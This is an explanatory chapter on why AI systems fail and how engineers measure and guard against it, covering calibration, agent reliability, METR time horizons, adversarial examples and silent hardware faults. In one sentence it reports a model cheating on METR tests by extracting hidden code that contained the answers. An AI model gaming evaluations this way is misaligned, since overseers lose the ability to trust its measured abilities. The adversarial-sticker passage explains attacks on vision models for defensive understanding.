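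In March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, that was enough time to stop. But the software was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it restarted its prediction of her path. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) calls this kind of gap an omission error, meaning that the designers gave the system no response to a situation it encounters.

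In December 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them pass school buses stopped with red lights flashing. The American road safety agency had opened an investigation that October, after a video showed a Waymo taxi in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty such incidents that autumn, some of them after a software update meant to prevent them. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, so the recall doesn't prove that the taxis were worse than people.

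### Overconfidence and calibration

A model's confidence often stays high when its accuracy falls, so designers can't rely on low confidence to make it stop or ask for help in time. Many image classifiers, for example, turn their internal scores into percentages that add up to 100. A model that can choose only between "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" must divide 100% among those three even if the camera shows a horse, and it may well give 97% to one of them.

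A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, testers sort N answers into B groups, or bins, by their stated confidence. For each bin b they record the number of answers n_b, the average confidence c_b and the share of correct answers y_b. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins:

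ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

The sum runs over all the bins, and a perfect score is zero. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. It assigns 95% confidence to 800 of its answers, and 90% of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 200, and 40% of those are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by eight percentage points on average.

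A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be unable to flag its own mistakes. If it gives 90% confidence to its answer on every scan and gets 90% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Designers also need discrimination, meaning that the model tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A low ECE at one hospital also doesn't guarantee a low ECE at another, because distribution shift can lower accuracy without lowering confidence.

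*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks in many steps. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and rated their own confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

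### Why average scores say little about safety

An average score counts all failures alike. If two systems each set the right drug dose 99 times in 100, they get the same score, even if one's wrong doses are off by 5% and the other's by a factor of ten. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, finds a similar spread among AI agents, whose failures are mostly benign but sometimes catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide an agent that does great harm in 1% of cases.

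A test result also depends on which cases the testers include. Most kilometres of driving are easy, so a self-driving taxi can have an excellent record per kilometre and still be dangerous near school buses. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a review of work up to January 2023, criticises machine-learning researchers for publishing mainly best-case performance. Researchers also commonly fail to report how much a result changes with the random numbers used in training.

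An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and never the other 20, so an operator can give it the 80 and keep the 20 for people. The second completes each task four times out of five, so an operator can't safely leave any task to it alone. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, finding its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

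They ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off wherever the settings allowed it. Consistency was low in all 15 models, and agents often failed tasks they had solved in other runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Many agents did worse when another model reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, but most coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

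The researchers used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single set of surrounding software, so other agents might do better. Still, an agent that has passed a test once may fail it the next day or when the wording changes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

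### Errors that build up over long tasks

Small chances of error accumulate. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an irreparable mistake at each step, it completes ten steps 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time, and five hundred steps less than 1% of the time.

The best-known measurements of this decline come from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains the method. METR records how long software engineers take on each task, usually over about four attempts, and combines the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

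On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Safety-critical work needs much higher success rates. For a safety function that rarely has to act, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands. These two horizons don't show how short a task would have to be for the agent to complete it 999 times in 1,000.

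METR's curve is logistic, so the natural logarithm of the odds of success rises by a fixed amount each time the task length halves. The odds are 1 to 1 at 4 hours 49 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so the logarithm rises by ln 4, or 1.39, over 3.42 halvings, which is about 0.405 per halving. At 99.9% the odds are 999 to 1, so the logarithm must rise by ln 999, or 6.91, which takes about 17 halvings. Halving 4 hours 49 minutes 17 times gives a task length of about 0.1 seconds.

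Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, in which the chance of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with half-life h then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for a success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes therefore puts the 99.9% horizon at about 25 seconds, but it puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

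| Required success rate | Logistic curve through both points | Constant failure rate from the 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds | 25 seconds |

Both 99.9% figures extrapolate far beyond the data. METR's public results for this suite contain 41,629 runs of more than 30 models. That averages at most about 1,300 runs per model across tasks of all lengths, which is too few to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 on short tasks. The figures from the two curves differ by a factor of almost 200, and an engineer could not use either in a safety calculation.

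Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis that uses a more flexible curve, in which agents fail less often per minute the further they get into a task. That curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long.

The apparent decline in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 60% chance in each hour of a hard one. In a suite with equal numbers of both, 35% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so only 25% of all surviving attempts fail in the second hour, even though the failure rate never changed within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like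 METR's cannot rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the failure rate changes, and Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model METR had run repeatedly. For the five strongest models in the older data, the runs suggested that the rate was neither constant nor falling. Early mistakes could be spoiling later steps, or long tasks could be harder per minute than short ones. The result rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in METR's newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

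The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

The 80% horizon has also grown more slowly than the more widely reported 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Estimates for single models are noisy, so the exact ratios mean little, but most of the measured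 progress was at a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable for a safety-critical part such as a brake.

The newest time horizons are longer and less certain. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A month later, METR (2026) reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as when the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*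 (2026). AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

Results from everyday work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models to users, so for a safety engineer the kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and therefore overstate what agents can do in messier work. That seems right, but OpenAI's success rates are also rising quickly.

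### Poor handover to a human

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the AI reaches its limits. The Uber test car had a safety driver, but she was looking at her phone until just before the crash. Watching a machine that almost always works is dull, and the supervisor gets less practice as the machine improves. When the person does have to take over, the situation tends to be one that was too hard for the machine, and they may have only seconds to understand it, like the lorry drivers in the simulator study.

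Asking for help at the right moment takes skill. Banerjee and Chanda describe a trade-off between asking people annoyingly often and failing to ask in critical cases. An overconfident system doesn't ask when it should, so people get no warning before it fails and have to notice the failure as well as correct it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a stop sign with a specially designed sticker. The attacker finds a case that the model can't handle and puts it in the taxi's path, without changing the taxi's rules.

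A simplified sign detector shows how tiny changes to an image can hide a stop sign from a model. Suppose the detector multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of plus or minus 0.001, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. A clear photograph of a sign scores 2. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.02, which is barely visible, always in the direction that lowers the total. The score falls by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 3, to −1, and the detector no longer reports the sign. Random changes of the same size nearly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.01. Real models are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes much as a weighted sum does.

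Testing on ordinary images would almost never reveal this weakness, because random variation almost never changes every pixel in the harmful direction. A failure rate of one in a million on ordinary roads therefore gives little assurance against someone searching for the one case that fails. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their tests, so good scores on their measures don't show that a system can withstand them. Karlapalem expects adversaries to exploit gaps in competency, for example by feeding false sensor data to an opponent's system.

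Developers can make these attacks harder by training a model on altered images, but this can reduce its accuracy on normal ones. For the taxi, a map that marks the stop sign is an easier defence, since a sticker doesn't change the map. Text that a model treats as an instruction is a different problem, because it changes the rules the system follows.

### The margin against incompetence

Operators can keep hard cases away from the system, or take decisions away from it when hard cases arrive. They can't add a fixed percentage of competence as a safety margin, the way engineers add extra steel to a beam.

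Narrowing the operating domain keeps a system away from hard cases. If a self-driving taxi was tested in rain but not snow, the operator can keep it in the depot when snow is forecast. Karlapalem recommends finding a safe operating zone for every component, and switching off or improving any component whose use would take it outside that zone. Driving more slowly also helps, since a car's braking distance at 30 km/h is about a third of what it is at 50. But the taxis earn nothing on snowy days, and their passengers may drive themselves instead, with all the risks of human driving. The system also has to be able to detect the border of its domain, because snow can begin mid-trip.

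Some unfamiliar cases occur inside the domain, so the system needs a way to detect them. One method measures how far a new image lies from the training images and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm for 1% of ordinary scenes. In 10,000 scenes it will produce, on average, about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. If the taxi brakes for every alarm, the ride will be miserable and the drivers behind may run into it. Banerjee and Chanda see the same conflict between caution and a smooth ride in driverless cars generally, because the software must ignore most apparent threats to keep the ride smooth. The detector can also miss the case that matters, since a man with a mirror may register as an ordinary street.

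Abstention means the system declines to decide when its confidence is low. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and the hospital sends the 200 scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If 35 of the mistakes are among those 200, the model makes only 15 in the 800 it keeps, and its error rate falls from 5% to just under 2%. If its confidence doesn't discriminate between correct and incorrect readings, the 200 scans will contain about ten of the mistakes, and the error rate on the rest will stay at about 5%. The hospital pays for a radiologist to read a fifth of the scans in either case, so it is worth measuring discrimination before relying on abstention as a safeguard.

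A moving car that is unsure what to do still has to do something. It can slow down, pull over or ask someone in the control room, but stopping in a tunnel may be worse than driving on. A control room with enough staff for an ordinary day can also have too few when many cars become uncertain for the same reason. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes. The operator needs at least 34 people to keep up. If it employs 40 and a power cut knocks out every traffic light in the city, the taxis may all ask at once, and the last will wait about 50 minutes.

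A safe handover needs a system that can predict its own limits early enough and a person who is ready to act. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to look up, understand the road and take the wheel, a car on a motorway at 120 km/h will travel 333 metres in that time. Sensors with a range of 250 metres would detect an obstacle too late. The car would have to slow to 90 km/h, or its maker would have to forbid reading, which would remove much of the car's appeal. Drivers also need to turn the automation off from time to time to stay in practice. Banerjee and Chanda would keep an engineer or emergency driver in every driverless car until experience justifies confidence in its safety. That adds a driver's wages, and a driver who is looking at a phone adds little safety.

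## Hardware failure: when the machine computes or senses wrongly

A driverless taxi that can handle every street in its city still needs working chips, cameras and cables. Engineers know a good deal about protecting these parts, because they can measure how often the parts break and install spares. Failures are hardest to handle when a part gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

### What breaks

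A memory chip stores each binary digit, or bit, as a tiny electric charge. A particle of cosmic radiation can disturb the charge and turn a 0 into a 1. This bit flip doesn't damage the memory cell, so the error disappears when the computer writes a new value there, whereas a worn cell, like the one that turned 12 metres into 140, remains faulty.

Processors can have lasting faults too. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces them to defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in use, and ageing. Some faults hold a connection permanently at 0 or 1. Others delay a signal slightly, so the processor miscalculates only at certain voltages or speeds. An engineer who tests it under other conditions may find nothing wrong.

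Sensors can also fail while still sending data. A camera may freeze and keep sending its last picture, and if that picture shows an empty road, the model will report an empty road even when it is working correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program that relied on a single angle sensor received false readings and pushed their noses down. The program contained no AI, but a trained model that relied on one sensor would have the same weakness.

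Power supplies and network links can also cause faults. A brief drop in voltage can restart a car's computer in the middle of a turn. An overloaded link may deliver an undamaged camera image half a second late, by which time a car at 50 km/h has moved seven metres.

### One flipped bit in a neural network

Most trained models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the total to the next layer. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. In 3.2 × 10⁵, 3.2 gives the digits and the exponent 5 gives the scale.

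BF16, a common format in AI, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If the exponent bits spell the number E and the fraction bits spell F, the stored value is normally (1 + F/128) × 2^(E − 127), with a plus or minus sign. The weight 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. FP16, another common format, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. A single flip changes the weight 0.5 as follows:

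| Flipped bit | Result in BF16 | Result in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.504 | 0.5005 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00000000000000000003 | 0.002 |
| First exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Flipping the last fraction bit of a BF16 weight changes the weight by less than 1%. Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent E, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes most weights in a trained network, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight enormous.

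Suppose a unit in the taxi's vision model responds to thin vertical edges. It has the weights 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5, and receives the inputs 1, 2 and 1, so its total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. In FP16, flipping the last fraction bit of the first weight barely changes the total, but flipping the first exponent bit raises it to 32,768. If the next layer multiplies this total by 0.1 and adds it to the score for "lamp post", that score becomes about 3,277, while the score for "pedestrian" is 6. When the model turns its scores into percentages, it assigns almost 100% to "lamp post", even if a person is standing in the road.

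In BF16 the same flip gives a total of 1.7 × 10³⁸, about half the largest number the format can hold. If a later layer pushes it over that limit, as may happen, the computer records infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, or "not a number", which spreads to every later sum that uses it. But a program can easily check for a NaN and stop the car, so the larger error may be safer than the smaller one.

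A flip in a stored weight affects every picture until the computer reloads the model, while an error in an intermediate result may be gone by the next picture, a thirtieth of a second later. Real faults can be more complex than this example. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) covers faults that flip several bits at once and errors that cluster in neighbouring calculations. It is based on three million hours of simulation of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI calculations. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose, which counts as intrusion.

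### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor produces a wrong result without signalling an error. Programmers rarely prepare for it because they are used to thinking of computers as "fail-stop", meaning that a computer either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (2021), a study by Google engineers, reports a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Usually only one core on a chip was faulty, and some cores went bad long after installation.

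Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that occasionally calculated a file's size as zero. Software treated those files as empty and did not decompress them, so they went missing from a database. The system reported no error when the calculation went wrong.

Later figures suggest that silent corruption is far more common than radiation damage. Meta (2025) reports that engineers had reduced radiation-type bit flips to about one fault per million devices, but that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand. Meta attributes this corruption to the denser silicon in AI chips. It gives no time period for either figure, so engineers can't convert them into failures per hour.

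Google has published rates of silent corruption in the training of its Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) expected it to affect training every week or two. For a later model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats involved genuine hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The true rate is probably higher, since the system did not repeat corrupted steps that looked normal.

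Less is known about inference, when a trained model answers users. Meta warns that a faulty device can give thousands of people wrong results, which can violate privacy or integrity policies, but it gives no separate rate for inference.

### Interruptions in large training runs

Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs that work in step, so one broken part can stop them all. To limit how much work is lost, they regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which they can restart. Several developers have published how often they had to restart. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the counts for the language models BLOOM and OPT, *LLM360 K2* (2025) for K2, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers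 Meta's more recent work.

| Training run | GPUs | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week |
| K2 | 480 | Hardware trouble almost every week |
| OPT | 992 | More than 40 interruptions in two weeks |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
| Meta's estimate | About 100,000 | One failure every 18 minutes |

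Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including six cases of silent corruption. In a later run, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

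ByteDance's experience was similar. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Only 148 incidents appeared as NaN values, while 5,506 jobs hung. Many of the incidents came from software or full disks, so the totals don't measure hardware quality. In one case of silent corruption, finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of stress testing.

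Even for hardware, a failure rate applies only to similar equipment under similar conditions, and it doesn't rise in exact proportion to the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's average time between failures as 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for one on 16,000. That is about 8,100 GPU-hours per failure for the small job and 43,000 for the large one. For 100,000 GPUs, though, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, while the rate from the 32,000-GPU run would produce one only every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server.

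A restart at 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised that share to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that most groups keep training while one recovers.

A hardware fault that stops a training run costs money but doesn't hurt anyone. A silent error is more worrying for safety because it can alter the finished model, so that a random fault in one chip becomes a systematic fault in every taxi that runs the model.

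### Do neural networks tolerate faults by nature?

Training should tolerate some hardware errors. It corrects the weights millions of times, so later corrections can repair an earlier mistake. It also commonly limits the size of each correction and averages the corrections from many GPUs, which dilutes an error from one of them.

Tyagi and colleagues tested this on two small language models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They simulated broken circuits in the design of a commercial GPU and collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained the models 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, replaying these patterns on one of the GPUs. In 57% to 76% of the runs, the final model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was within 1% of normal. Faults active in at most 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity.

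With a fault active in every step, FP16 models had a median perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but one run in twenty finished with a perplexity of 192.4 or higher. Some models with nearly normal perplexity also did worse on reading and reasoning tests. An operator who checked only the training curves could have put them into service.

The number format affected how a run failed, which matters for safety because a crash is better than a finished model with a hidden defect. For the smaller model, 16.7% of FP16 runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed perplexity. The figures were 26.9% and 6.3% in BF16, and 41.9% and 0.5% in FP8, which uses only eight bits. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, but BF16 has a far wider range than FP16. The worked example suggests another explanation for BF16, which is that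 a flipped exponent bit can produce a number so large that it soon becomes infinity.

Tests on real faulty servers also gave mixed results. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service for silent corruption. They ran identical training on each faulty server and on a healthy one. In the worst case, the error in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, was 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they trained models from scratch, the training curves on faulty and healthy servers looked almost the same, even though the weights drifted apart.

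This drift was often harmless. When Ma and colleagues gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. The answers differed no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But on one server, an error disrupted training near the end, and the model's accuracy on one task was zero instead of 91%. On other servers, the same kind of disruption happened in the middle of training and did no lasting harm, because the model had time to recover.

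Meta says that training is naturally resilient to only a limited subset of silent corruptions. The two studies don't really contradict this. Most networks survived most faults, but a few were ruined, sometimes without any sign in the usual measurements. The exact percentages may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Training on more GPUs dilutes some errors further through averaging, but it also leads to more faults.

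Tolerance of hardware errors during training is also weak evidence that a self-driving taxi can tolerate them on the road. A training run has millions of later steps to correct an error, but the taxi may have to brake based on the next camera image.

### The degraded Claude responses of 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) found three overlapping causes, none of them broken hardware. The symptoms still looked much like those of failing chips. The same question could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters.

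The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8% of them, to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread its load made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again, so a few people had a very bad experience while others noticed nothing.

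The second was a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, which explains the stray Thai.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes each word by calculating a probability for every candidate and drawing one from the most likely. Parts of this calculation ran at different precision and could give different answers for which candidate was most likely, so that candidate was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. A fast method for finding the most likely candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.

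All three were systematic faults. The chips executed their instructions correctly, and nobody had changed the rules the models followed. Under the definitions used here, the failure was incompetence, although the faults were in the software around the trained model, which had lost none of its ability. Replaying the requests on a correctly configured computer would have given good answers, which could have led investigators to suspect broken chips instead. They could check by repeating the calculation on a second server of the same type with the same software. A compiler bug would produce the same error on both servers, while a defective chip would make their results differ.

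Anthropic gives several reasons why finding the causes took so long. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms and their frequency differed between them. The compiler bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

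Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. That delay may be tolerable for a chatbot, but a hospital could not wait a month for complaints to reveal wrong drug doses. In the postmortem, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### The margin against hardware failure

Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers by adding extra bits. In a simple scheme, nine bits sit in a three-by-three grid, and an extra bit at the end of each row and column makes the number of 1s in that line even. If one of the nine flips, one row and one column will each have an odd number of 1s, and the computer corrects the bit where they cross. Real memory typically uses a more efficient code, with 8 extra bits for every 64, which corrects one flipped bit and detects two.

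Suppose each of these 72 bits has one chance in a billion of flipping in an hour, and the computer checks and repairs the memory every hour. Two flips in the same group of 72 are then about 28 million times less likely than one. But this memory can't detect arithmetic errors, so if a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory will store the wrong result.

Engineers can apply the grid idea to a neural network's multiplications by adding up rows and columns and checking that the totals agree. Ma and colleagues found that this did not detect errors reliably on their faulty servers. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Designers must choose how large a difference counts as an error, and they either miss small errors or get false alarms. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026)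 avoids this problem for models that calculate with whole numbers. Its method finds the row, column and exact size of an error, and operators can use records of these errors to remove a GPU that is getting worse. The checker can also break, so it has to fail safely.

#### Comparing and voting

Another protection is to do each calculation twice. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes a method that runs a program twice, compares the final results and, if they differ, repeats only the parts that were wrong. A car can't wait for a second run, so its maker may install two processors that execute the same instructions at almost the same time while a circuit compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, one processor is wrong, but the circuit can't identify which one, so the car has to stop or switch to a backup.

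With three processors, the car can follow the majority. If each processor gives a wrong answer during a shift with probability p, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million.

| Arrangement | Chance per shift that a wrong answer gets through | Chance per shift that a disagreement stops the computers |
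|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Two that compare | At most 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Three that vote | At most 3 in 100 million | At most 3 in 100 million |

The second computer provides almost all the protection against wrong answers. The third mainly keeps the taxi running, by making disagreements that stop the computers thousands of times rarer. A third computer is worth buying when stopping is dangerous.

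Voting also loses its advantage if nobody repairs or replaces failed computers. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single computer lasts 100,000 hours on average. A group of three that needs two working computers lasts only 83,000, because there are more computers that can fail. The operator therefore has to test the computers often and replace a faulty one before a second fails. The calculation assumes the computers don't share a power supply or anything else that could stop them together.

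For sensors, the computer can use the middle of three readings instead of a majority vote. If three sensors measure the distance to a bus as 12, 12.1 and 140 metres, the car uses 12.1. Designers can also number each camera image so that the computer can detect when the same image keeps arriving.

#### Screening and a safe state

Operators can search for bad chips before the chips do harm. Meta tests its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. It also runs shorter tests alongside normal work, and these cover the fleet in days. With a 60-day interval, a chip that goes bad at a random moment stays in service for 30 days on average if the next full test is the first to catch it. Screening can also miss defects that appear only under heavy load or with particular data. Some of the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied had passed their first tests and failed only after use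 in training.

Monitoring the training itself catches some of the remaining faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on two small models with artificial faults. It caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other, but fewer than half of those that affected only ten numbers. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. A false alarm does little harm because the computer only has to repeat a step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that repeating the latest step could effectively limit the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

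A moving taxi can't return to a checkpoint after a failure, so it needs a safe state, which is a condition it can still reach and in which it does no harm. A train can usually stop on the track, and a valve in a chemical plant can have a spring that closes it when the power fails. A taxi on a motorway has to reach the hard shoulder first, so it needs a simple backup computer with its own power supply and enough sensors to steer and brake for perhaps half a minute. A ventilator in intensive care can't safely stop, so it needs voting or a standby machine.

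### Why failure rates mislead for learned models

All these calculations assume random, independent faults. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns against applying the same methods to trained models. One of these methods is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a system's parts, how each can fail and what would follow. Khlaaf argues that it was designed for defects in components and overlooks harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole system.

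The voting formula can badly overstate protection when the computers make the same errors. Suppose a vision model misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and an engineer installs it on three computers. The formula gives a miss rate of 3 in 100 million. But the three identical copies miss the same pedestrians, so the actual rate is still one in 10,000, more than 3,000 times higher. Different models might miss different pedestrians, but the engineer would need evidence that their errors are independent.

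A model's failure rate also depends on where people use it. The same self-driving taxi, if mirrors confuse it, may fail once a year in one city and once a week in another with a large furniture market, where it meets more mirrors. A memory chip would fail about as often in both cities if the temperature were the same.

Khlaaf also objects that machine-learning models behave non-deterministically. This argument is weaker, because statistics handles random variation well. If a model missed pedestrians independently and at random, three copies would help as much as the formula predicts, but most of its mistakes are not random in this way.

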